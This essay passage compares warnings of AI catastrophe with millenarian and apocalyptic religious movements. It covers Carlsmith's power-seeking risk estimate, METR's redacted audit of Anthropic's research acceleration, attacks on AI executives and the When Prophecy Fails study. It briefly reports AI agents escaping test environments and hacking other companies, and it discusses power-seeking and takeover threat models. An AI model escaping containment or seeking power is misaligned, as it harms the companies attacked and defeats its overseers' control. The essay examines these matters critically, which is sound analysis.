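- Premillennialists expect the world to become terrible before Christ returns to put it right. They generally believe that people can't influence the timing or the result, and can only save souls in the meantime. Hughes finds a secular version among Marxists who expected capitalism to bring about the revolution by its own workings.
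- Amillennialists believe that the millennium has already begun in some institution, even though bad things still happen. Augustine's followers saw it in the Church, and some Maoists outside China saw it in Mao's regime.
- Postmillennialists believe that people must accomplish certain things before the millennium can come. This conviction inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol, and it also has a counterpart in Lenin's idea that workers might wander for centuries without a revolutionary party to lead them.

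Hughes also separates hopeful movements from gloomy ones, and says that very few have been entirely without hope. Even in the Norse myth of Ragnarok, in which gods and humans are defeated and the earth is destroyed, a new earth appears and the few survivors live in peace. The idea of an end with nothing after it became popular only in more secular times, especially once people began to fear nuclear weapons.

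Hughes draws four biases from this history, and they don't correspond one to one with the three theological positions. The utopian bias, which he calls manic, makes people too optimistic, so they underestimate dangers. The apocalyptic or depressive bias makes them too pessimistic. The fatalist bias convinces them that no action can make a difference. The messianic bias convinces them that a particular person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the good outcome. Messianists do act, but Hughes thinks they want approval for their own mission more than public support for a policy. He warns that impatience with politics can also make authoritarian rule or violence attractive, especially when believers have divided the world into friends and enemies of the cause.

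Hughes believes that all four biases lead people to underestimate collective action. He advises practising "historically informed cognitive therapy", which means looking for evidence and alternative analyses that would undermine one's own reaction. He also recommends asking in every case how politics and state policy could change the outcome, and regulating whole fields of technology instead of vilifying particular scientists or companies. In the abstract of *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, he describes the aim as separating grounded risk assessments from their "psycho-cultural baggage".

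Hughes doesn't want to get rid of the emotion, though, because it can be useful. His example is the Year 2000 problem. Programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many people feared that computers would read 2000 as 1900 and that power plants and air traffic control would fail. Some Christians saw a sign of the end times, and some secular pessimists bought generators and guns. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and replacements. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many analysts credited the repairs. Hughes concedes that people still disagree about how much of the spending was necessary.

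Fear can also lead governments to spend money on the wrong threat. Hughes argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the American government concentrated on bioterrorism at the expense of pandemic flu, which was both more likely and more deadly. In the same work, published twelve years before the Covid-19 pandemic, he adds that governments had perhaps not felt enough apocalyptic anxiety about new plagues.

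The scheme is difficult to apply to pessimism, because nobody can call pessimism excessive without first knowing how large the danger is. Hughes acknowledges this, writing that apocalyptic anxiety was "entirely warranted" during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and that humanity really would be helpless against a gamma-ray burst from colliding neutron stars. A critic who finds a forecast of AI catastrophe too gloomy therefore still has to argue about how dangerous AI is. Fatalism is easier to check for, because we don't have to agree on the odds to see whether a speaker has considered what people might do.

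### Three ways to predict an AI catastrophe

Predictions about AI take at least three forms, and only one, the flat statement that something will happen, is fatalistic on its face. In a passage that Hughes quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote, "Our artificial progeny will grow away from and beyond us." Moravec added that humans who stay too long on "slow Earth" may routinely be eaten for their matter and energy. They could escape by leaving and being transformed, but he offered no way to stop the process.

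Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to the same form from the opposite starting point. In an April 2022 post about what he called "death with dignity", he wrote that "survival is unattainable" and that people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. Readers have argued about how seriously to take the post, partly because he published it as an April Fools' piece. But he defined dignity in terms of humanity's chances of survival, so people would earn it by continuing to improve those chances, however small. Despite his tragic tone, his practical advice assumed that there was still a slight chance of preventing catastrophe.

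The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a condition in its title. "It" is superintelligence made with anything like present methods, and they call for an international halt to its development. This second form of warning, "will happen unless", leaves the decision to the audience, but people can still make it with extreme confidence. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain about what would happen if somebody built superintelligence, and readers may reasonably doubt that anyone could know this. If such confidence is a fault, it is a different one from fatalism, and critics need a separate argument against it.

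The third form attaches a probability to an outcome under stated conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report on whether AI systems that seek power could cause a catastrophe by 2070. He broke the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened. He gave 65% to the relevant systems being feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to safe versions being much harder to make than dangerous ones that look attractive. He then gave 65% to some of these systems seeking power in very damaging ways, 40% to this growing until humanity lost all power, and 95% to that loss being an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the six figures gives

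0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, but a reader who disagrees can replace any one of them and see how much the total changes. Each step is also a place where people might intervene. Better safety methods would lower the 40% for the third step, for instance.

A probability stated without conditions gives little information about whether the catastrophe can be prevented. When Evan Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, the figure presumably includes some guess about how hard people will try to prevent it. Listeners may interpret it like the odds of a hurricane, which don't depend on what anyone decides. The AI Futures Project is clearer in *AI 2040*, where it expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing decisive.

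### "It is coming regardless"

Predictions that nobody can stop AI are also common among people who expect it to go well. Ray Kurzweil has insisted that the trends he charts continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. He calls the coming change "a rupture in the fabric of human history". Hughes found that most believers in the singularity treat technical progress as independent of human choice and dismiss the possibility that wars, bans, energy shortages or incompetence might halt it. He cites historians of technology who object that Kurzweil leaves out trends that stalled because a design failed or people were slow to adopt it.

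The companies that build AI have made similar claims. OpenAI wrote of AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". A few months later, its leaders argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might not work anyway. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes the company's strategy as a bet that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front.

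In O'Leary's terms this position is a mixture, because it treats the arrival of powerful AI as fixed and what happens afterwards as open. Lindsey's later books similarly described an end that nobody could prevent and important work for the right people to do before it came. Anthropic's argument also risks what Hughes calls the messianic bias, because it gives a special role to one kind of company. The resemblance doesn't make the argument wrong. Sometimes a competitor will build the technology if a company holds back, and Hughes allows that particular people sometimes have unique roles in history.

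The claim that nobody can stop the race is a prediction about what people will choose, unlike a claim that nobody can stop an earthquake, and some of those making it are among the people choosing. If every laboratory carries on because it expects the others to, the prediction comes true partly because they all believed it. OpenAI gave reasons that outsiders can examine, including falling costs and a growing number of developers. The plan in *AI 2040* is a partial answer to them, since it relies on governments finding and inspecting nearly all the advanced chips. A reader can compare the two arguments and decide that one is weaker, which would be impossible if either side were appealing to destiny.

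People who warn about AI sometimes make inevitability claims as well. *AI 2040* rejects an outright end to development as unrealistic, and it is fair to ask for the same kind of evidence for that claim. In 2000, by contrast, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for the whole world to voluntarily give up dangerous research in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, although Hughes notes that he was reluctant to support legal bans.

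### What people who expect the end want done

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White, Shariff and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who expect the world to end soon stop trying to save it. After six pilot studies with 2,079 people, they registered their analysis plan in advance and surveyed 1,409 adults in the United States. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. About a third expected the world to end within their lifetime. Because the researchers recruited for religious variety, that share may not be exact for the whole country.

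Their questionnaire measured five beliefs about the end of the world: how close it was, whether humans would cause it, whether God or another supernatural force would cause it, how much personal control the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to read about one category of global risk, according to *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026). People rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme action against it. The extreme measures included spending a tenth of national income on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

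People who thought the end was near judged the risks more severe and were more supportive of extreme action. Those who thought humans would cause the end also saw greater risk. Belief in a divine cause predicted less support for extreme action. These patterns remained after the researchers controlled for political conservatism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency towards conspiracy theories. "It's not that these believers don't care about the future," Billet said in *Apocalypse now?*, UC Irvine's account of the work.

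People can believe that both humans and God will shape how the world ends. Most participants in every religious group agreed that humans would play a part in the fate of the species, and many evangelicals and Muslims also expected God to bring about the end. People who thought the end would be good were more willing than others to support drastic measures against global threats, which puzzled the researchers.

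The survey is useful evidence against treating all expectation of the end as passivity, but it can't show that the beliefs cause the attitudes. Low support for "extreme action" is also an imperfect measure of giving up, because a person might oppose martial law for reasons unrelated to fatalism. Research on climate change is less clear-cut, and *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a cross-national study, describes the evidence on eschatology and climate attitudes as mixed.

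The survey provides even less evidence about AI in particular. DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) shows that AI was one example in a "technological" category that also included disinformation. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime tend to see risks "like climate change, pandemics or AI" as more severe, but the published accounts give no separate figure for AI. People who warn of AI catastrophe mostly describe an end that is near, caused by humans and bad. In the survey, the beliefs that the end is near and that humans will cause it were associated with alarm, but neither belief shows whether the alarm was justified.

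### Why asking for prevention is not enough

A person who campaigns to prevent a catastrophe can't consistently believe that it is fated. The Center for AI Safety's statement, the pause letter, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and *AI 2040* all differ from Miller's prophecy in this respect, because they present the predicted event as something that should be prevented and might be.

Warnings of AI catastrophe are not so clearly different from the avertive apocalypticism of Veronica Lueken, who taught that penance and the rosary might still hold off a comet. Jonah's prophecy also allowed for the disaster to be averted. In *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, Steve Rayner observes that prophecies of doom have typically come with moral demands, often for reforms that would avert the disaster, and he finds the same demands in modern warnings that claim a scientific basis. The prophecy in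 Ruby Thelot's six-stage plot, published by the Social Science Research Council, is also a moral call to action.

Asking for action doesn't by itself count against AI warnings, because secular warnings do it too. Engineers who report a cracked dam, for example, may also suggest repairing it. But it doesn't count in favour of AI warnings either, since Lueken also asked for action.

Lueken's case differs from the dam in how the remedy is supposed to work. Penance stops a comet only if God has promised to stop it in return, and her followers had her word for that. Repairing a dam works because of the physical properties of its materials. The chip inspections in *AI 2040* are closer to the dam repair. Training a powerful AI system takes a great many chips, so a government that controls the chips can limit the training, and a sceptic can investigate whether that is true. The six-month pause was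 a less certain remedy. Its supporters wanted laboratories to use the time to develop shared safety rules, which was an understandable aim, but it was hard to say why six months would be enough.

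## Who speaks, on what evidence, and to what community

Veronica Lueken's followers could not question the Virgin Mary themselves, so whether they accepted the prophecy depended on whether they believed Lueken. Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone also rely on somebody else, since few of them have ever trained a large model. Patients rely on doctors in much the same way, so reliance alone doesn't make a warning prophetic. Whether a warning is prophetic depends on why listeners trust the speaker and on what a doubter could do to check whether that trust is deserved.

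### Charisma, secrets and signs

The German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons people accept authority. They may obey because a custom is old, because a rule gives some office the right to command, or because they regard a particular person as extraordinary. Weber called the last charismatic authority. For Weber, charisma lasts only as long as followers recognise it, and a prophet who stops providing proof of a special gift will eventually lose it. David Koresh taught the Branch Davidians that he was the one who could open the seven seals described in Revelation. His followers knew the Bible well and could argue with him about a verse, but they could not check whether he was the person in the text.

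Millenarian prophets often claim to know something hidden. Annie Besant's Masters, for example, were supposed to communicate with only a few Theosophists. Prophets may also teach followers to read the news as signs, as Hal Lindsey did with events in the Middle East. Almost any headline can count as a sign, because war is taken to confirm the prophecy and peace can be taken as the false peace before the end. Followers who learn to read the signs come to see themselves as an enlightened minority among people who are asleep or wicked.

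Individuals matter a lot in warnings about AI too. Many people first took the danger seriously when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to talk about it. But Hinton earned his reputation with results that other laboratories could reproduce, and people with the same standing publicly disagree with him. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. A listener who defers to Hinton therefore has to explain why they don't defer to LeCun, and eventually has to examine their arguments. Hinton is also an expert in building neural networks, not in how governments and companies will behave.

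### Singler's two groups

Beth Singler, a British anthropologist, has studied two communities interested in AI, one hopeful and one afraid. In her 2019 account, she asked what forms anxiety took in each group and which older stories lay behind it.

The hopeful group was a philosophical society founded by undergraduates. About sixty people, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science, attended its two-day conference at an old British university in March 2016. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. On the first day, people joined discussion groups based on how much they already knew about the society's aims. One speaker, whom Singler calls E, told the audience that they had an urgent duty to end suffering, if necessary by redesigning the human mind, and that writing journal articles was not enough. When Singler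 suggested to some members that their search for an ultimate moral truth sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

The fearful group was LessWrong, an online forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better. It is the main meeting place of the "rationalists", a loose community that has worried about AI for longer than almost anyone else. In a 2016 survey of members, 84% of those who answered a question about religion held no religious views. Singler concentrated on an episode from 2010, when a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it, and might even torment digital copies of people who had died. By this argument, just reading the post was dangerous, so people named the idea Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that was deadly to look at. Yudkowsky wrote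 that the post had done real psychological damage to some readers, and he banned the topic, which helped to make it famous.

This episode resembles esoteric religion more than any other episode in the history of AI risk does. It involved a secret that was dangerous to learn and an influential founder who decided that nobody should discuss it. Some members immediately noticed the likeness and compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God as a bet against damnation, and to what they had heard at Sunday school.

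Singler concluded that both groups were responding to anxiety about the present, and that both drew on religious patterns, perhaps without realising it. She also thought that talk of an AI apocalypse works as moral commentary and a call to action as much as a prediction. Her evidence supports this as a description of how some people talked. But she spent only two days with one group and mostly read the other without taking part. She withheld the first group's name to protect its members, which was reasonable but means that nobody can check her account. The conference was not about the danger of AI, and the basilisk was one member's argument, which Yudkowsky suppressed and did not endorse. So her study, which had a different aim, doesn't show how a typical safety researcher estimates the risk.

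One detail in her account helps distinguish signs from evidence. During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. People on Twitter wrote that now they were scared, while a speaker at the conference was pleased because he had won a bet about when a machine would do this. Both saw the match as a clue to the future, but the speaker would have lost money if the machine had taken much longer. Lindsey's readers, by contrast, never had to say in advance which headlines would count as evidence against him.

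### Books, jargon and sacrifices

Some resemblances don't depend on the basilisk. Many people who worry about AI have read the same few founding texts, above all Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's long series of essays, the Sequences. They also have their own vocabulary. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, uses the abbreviations SAR, TED-AI, RSI and ECI, among others. SAR stands for "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely entirely on its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Jargon like this can show who belongs and keep strangers out. But it can be translated into plain English, and a company's staffing decisions would give an outsider some idea of whether it had a SAR.

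The community is also small, and its members depend on one another's work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. In November 2026 she wrote a post about one of METR's reports and thanked Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for their comments. Four days later, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their forecast with several colleagues and named the same METR report as their biggest single source. There is nothing improper about this, and researchers in most fields read each other's drafts. But an outsider who counted the report, the post and the forecast as three independent warnings would be counting the same evidence more than once.

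Insiders and outsiders are both aware of the division between them. Wennerberg went to a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, and asked why people who fear extinction have so little to do with people who protest against data centres. The audience laughed. On the other side, the forecaster Peter Wildeford has jokingly called the public, himself included, "plebs", because AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. This gap in knowledge is real, but it comes from access to the unreleased models, which someone can get by joining one of these companies, without a conversion.

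Some people have also rearranged their lives around the danger. According to Wennerberg, members of the protest group Stop AI lived in homeless shelters when they moved to Oakland, California, to campaign full time. He finds them easier to understand than the researchers who calmly discuss and chart extinction. He writes that he would be out of his mind if he believed the researchers' numbers.

Sacrifice is good evidence that people mean what they say, but not that they are right. Calm isn't evidence that they are lying, since surgeons are also calm when the stakes are high. Singler also mentions the pledge that many supporters of effective altruism make to give away at least a tenth of their income. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it overlaps with LessWrong. She compares the pledge to a religious tithe, which seems fair. But people make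 it for life or until they retire, which is odd for anyone who is sure the world is about to end.

### Arguments that outsiders can join

Disagreement among people who warn about AI doesn't set them apart from sects, whose members also argue. It matters more whether evidence can settle an argument against the most powerful person in it. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a good example, because Anthropic has more money, more data and better models than METR. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating its research was very low. METR (2026) replied in a May review that it would probably have disagreed based on that report alone, but accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It also recommended that Anthropic survey more staff about their use of AI and give them more precise answer choices.

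The forecasters similarly explain their reasoning. Lifland and colleagues describe several methods of predicting a SAR, show that they give different dates, discuss why their previous model went wrong, and ask readers to correct mistakes. Someone who thinks the whole exercise is misguided can at least say which assumption is to blame, whereas Koresh's followers had nothing comparable to examine.

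People outside the community also reached similar worries separately, some long before LessWrong existed. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that pursue goals their makers did not really want. Hinton changed his mind late in his career, when he came to think that digital networks might learn better than brains, partly because many copies can share what each has learned. Bostrom's book had been in print for nine years by then, so Hinton's worry may not have been wholly independent of the community's. But his reason came from his own field, and other specialists can examine it.

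Outsiders can also check that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in 2026 and hacked other companies, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*. People at the hacked companies could know that something had broken in without believing anything about superintelligence. Getting from these incidents to human extinction would take many more steps, and people can dispute every one of them.

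### The redacted report

Checking and trusting were much harder to tell apart in the METR report that Cotra and the forecasters used. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That question is central to the extinction argument, which usually begins with AI helping to design its successors. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

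The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR discloses in a notice at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

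The forecasters nevertheless relied on the report when they moved their prediction for a SAR to 2027. Their warning that humanity may end therefore rests partly on documents their readers are not allowed to read, which could understandably remind a critic of revelation.

Joseph Smith, who founded the Latter Day Saint movement in 1830, said that he had translated the Book of Mormon from golden plates. Eleven men signed statements that they had seen the plates, which Smith said he later returned to an angel. METR's staff are also witnesses of a sort, and the public has to take their word for what they saw. But Anthropic still has the files they examined, so another team could study them and reach a different conclusion, and a court or legislature might force the company to produce them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recommends that Congress issue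 a subpoena, crediting the idea to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

British politicians have already asked for the full report, whereas Smith's critics had nobody to write to. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, requested it in late November, and Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter under the same heading, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

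The auditors also published findings that were awkward for the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

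METR also does not seem to have been looking for the result it found. Mowshowitz notes, with some exasperation, that the team had not expected a large acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Evaluators who change their minds can still be wrong, but it is harder to accuse them of treating everything as a sign of catastrophe.

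### How far to trust the auditor

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

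Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out some conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company under evaluation. That addresses financial ties but not friendships. Social ties don't show that anyone at METR slanted the results, and the unwelcome findings are some evidence that no one did. But people who share friends and assumptions can make the same honest mistake, and a rule against owning shares won't prevent that.

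*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published before METR's report on Anthropic, says that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie. As far as possible, though, they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions, without having to trust the evaluators' judgement. METR's report falls well short of this standard. By METR's own account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

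Their main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many tests of AI ability. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models.

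Someone who looks only at these numbers could reasonably believe the speedup is large or modest. Cotra (2026), who had read the public report but not the full one, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had apparently already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause.

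Readers have even less evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no bottleneck that would stop it, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. George Hotz based his objection to a sudden takeoff on such bottlenecks, citing late parts and three-month waits for chips. Readers who share his doubts can learn that METR disagrees, but not why in enough detail to respond.

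The report is more credible than a vision but less credible than a published experiment. It gives outsiders good reason to think that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but weaker reason to accept a specific estimate of how much. A forecast based on the report can't be more certain than the report itself, however careful the calculations.

### Warning about one's own work

Anthropic is also one of the organisations giving the warning. Unlike millenarian groups that waited for an event from outside, the head of an AI laboratory who fears what it is making could tell the staff to stop. The Millerites could not postpone the return of Christ, and Lueken could try to influence comets only through prayer.

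People at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, because they use the unreleased models every day. Some of what they say also carries a legal risk. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The statement appeared in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits. Critics answer that calling a product frightening also makes it sound impressive, which is a reason to look for support beyond the company's own statements.

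Outsiders can also compare what the builders say with what they do. Wennerberg finds it very strange that Evan Hubinger could think AI might well kill everybody and respond by leading safety work at a company that builds it. Hubinger's choice makes sense if powerful AI is coming regardless and careful people can make it safer. If it isn't coming regardless, he may be helping to cause the catastrophe he fears, which a Millerite could hardly have done.

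AI companies have shown some signs of restraint. In September 2026, Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. White cites Dario Amodei's call that month for companies to "pace the frontier", and his later proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. Yet in the same letter White withholds METR's evidence because it is commercially sensitive and might speed up other developers. Byrne took this as further reason to worry that the companies put competition before public safety.

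White's two reasons are compatible. If speed is dangerous, publishing instructions for going faster would increase the danger. But outsiders cannot tell which cuts protected the public and which protected the company's lead. Byrne's offer of confidentiality would largely meet both concerns, since a committee could read the material without passing it to a rival.

### When groups turn violent

A few millenarian groups have tried to bring about a catastrophe themselves. In March 1995, members of the Japanese movement Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader foretold a devastating world war, released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Aum had built a plant to make the gas, which makes it a rare case of a group that could produce what it prophesied, although Aum, unlike the AI companies, intended to kill people.

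In a 2000 book, Catherine Wessinger described three ways such groups become involved in violence. Outsiders may attack a group they think is dangerous, as happened to the Branch Davidians. A fragile group may turn to violence when internal problems and outside pressure threaten its goal, as happened in 1978 at Jonestown, the preacher Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana, where more than 900 people died. A revolutionary group believes it must destroy the existing order by force. These descriptions can overlap. Aum, for example, was fragile before it attacked the subway. The danger grows when members are cut off from other people, depend on one leader, and divide humanity into good and evil.

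Most people who warn about AI have ordinary jobs, argue with their opponents in public and follow no prophet. But the belief that people can still prevent the catastrophe carries a risk of violence. Unlike a comet, AI is built by people who can be found at their offices and homes, and someone who thinks they are about to kill everyone might decide that attacking them is self-defence. Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a treaty, but has rejected violence by individuals. Most people accept that distinction between states and private citizens, but a desperate reader might not.

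Stop AI has mainly practised civil disobedience. Wennerberg describes arrests of members who chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and says infighting and splinter groups troubled the organisation. In November 2025, Stop AI announced that it had expelled a co-founder who, it said, had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The episode shows how a small, frightened group can become unstable, but Stop AI also said it had warned the police of a possible danger to AI developers. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

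The most serious attack on an AI executive came on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson. Officers found a manifesto that advocated killing the chief executives of AI companies and their investors. He pleaded not guilty. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police also looked for a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) mentions new details about his mental health.

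Threats against AI companies have increased, but they don't all come from a fear of extinction. Ellis and colleagues describe a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name and allegedly threatened employees' children as "punishment" for a supposed theft. Disruptive protests aren't always violent, either. In August 2026, police removed 13 students from OpenAI's Washington office after a two-hour occupation, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

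The Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community, are the deadliest case connected with it. American authorities have linked people associated with the group to six deaths, including that of a Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. The group combined ideas about AI with militant veganism and bitter quarrels with other rationalists, and the killings were not attacks on AI laboratories. Still, the group's isolation and devotion to one person's teaching closely resemble what Wessinger describes.

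Very few people are involved in these cases. The attack on Altman's house led to a case with one defendant, and the police were looking for one possible helper. Stop AI expelled one man, and news reports have connected about a dozen people with the Zizians. By comparison, more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 pause letter.

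## What religious movements do when a prophecy fails

Groups that expect the end of the world rarely attack anyone. Far more often, the expected day passes uneventfully and they have to decide what to do next. A famous theory predicts that they will believe more firmly and start recruiting, which makes it easy to use against anyone who warns of AI catastrophe, misses a date and goes on warning. But the theory's best-known evidence comes from one small group near Chicago, and archival research has shown that much of the published account of that group is wrong.

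### Dorothy Martin's flood

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, Illinois, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages, many of them by guiding her hand as she wrote. She was influenced partly by Theosophy, the movement Annie Besant had led. In 1954 the messages predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would collect her followers the day before. Her main supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor who treated students at what is now Michigan State University, and his wife Lillian. Both were former Christian missionaries.

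Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, learned of the prediction from a newspaper. They joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and published the story in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). To prepare for the saucers, the followers practised a password ("I left my hat at home") and removed every piece of metal from their clothes. Nobody came for them. Early on the morning of the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message that the flood was cancelled because the group had spread so much light. According to the psychologists, followers who had turned reporters away now phoned them and announced that they would sing carols on Christmas Eve, hoping the aliens were only late.

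Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, his name for the discomfort people feel when two things they believe, or a belief and an action, contradict each other. Martin's followers could have removed the discomfort by giving up the prophecy. If that was too painful, they could look for support elsewhere, and every new convert would make the belief seem more reasonable. The psychologists expected stronger belief and more recruiting only under five conditions:

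- the believer holds the belief with deep conviction, and it affects how they behave;
- the believer has done something for its sake that is hard to undo, such as giving up a job;
- the belief is specific enough for events in the real world to refute it;
- the refuting evidence arrives, and the believer recognises it;
- the believer has the support of other believers.

When a belief is plainly refuted, it becomes hard to keep, but people who are deeply convinced of it and have made sacrifices for it also find it hard to give up. The psychologists thought the outcome depended on whether believers had the company of others who shared the belief, because few people could hold out against the facts on their own. They suggested that the same process had driven the Millerites and perhaps even the first Christians after the crucifixion.

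### What the archive showed

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar trained in political science, checked the book's account against UFO magazines of the time and a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. He concluded that every major claim in the book was false.

The theory depended on the group doing little to spread its beliefs before the flood date and much more after it. But Laughead sent his first announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. A magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September, including his plans for a book of Martin's teachings, and printed a second letter in October, though Festinger and his colleagues wrote that the first announcement apparently led to nothing. Martin's messages had been telling her to spread the news since the spring, and parents' groups in her neighbourhood objected to her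 talking to their children about it. The researchers' own notes describe Laughead trying to persuade five teenage boys before the flood date. He told them that only 144,000 people would be saved, and added, "You see, that's pretty select, isn't it?"

Some of Kelly's other evidence of early recruiting is less decisive. Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing" on 18 December, but the saucers had already failed to arrive once by then, so a defender of the theory could count this as a response to failure. Kelly objects that the psychologists classified similar conversations in whichever way suited their theory. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they treated the visit as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and they presented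 this as an example of the group's recruiting technique.

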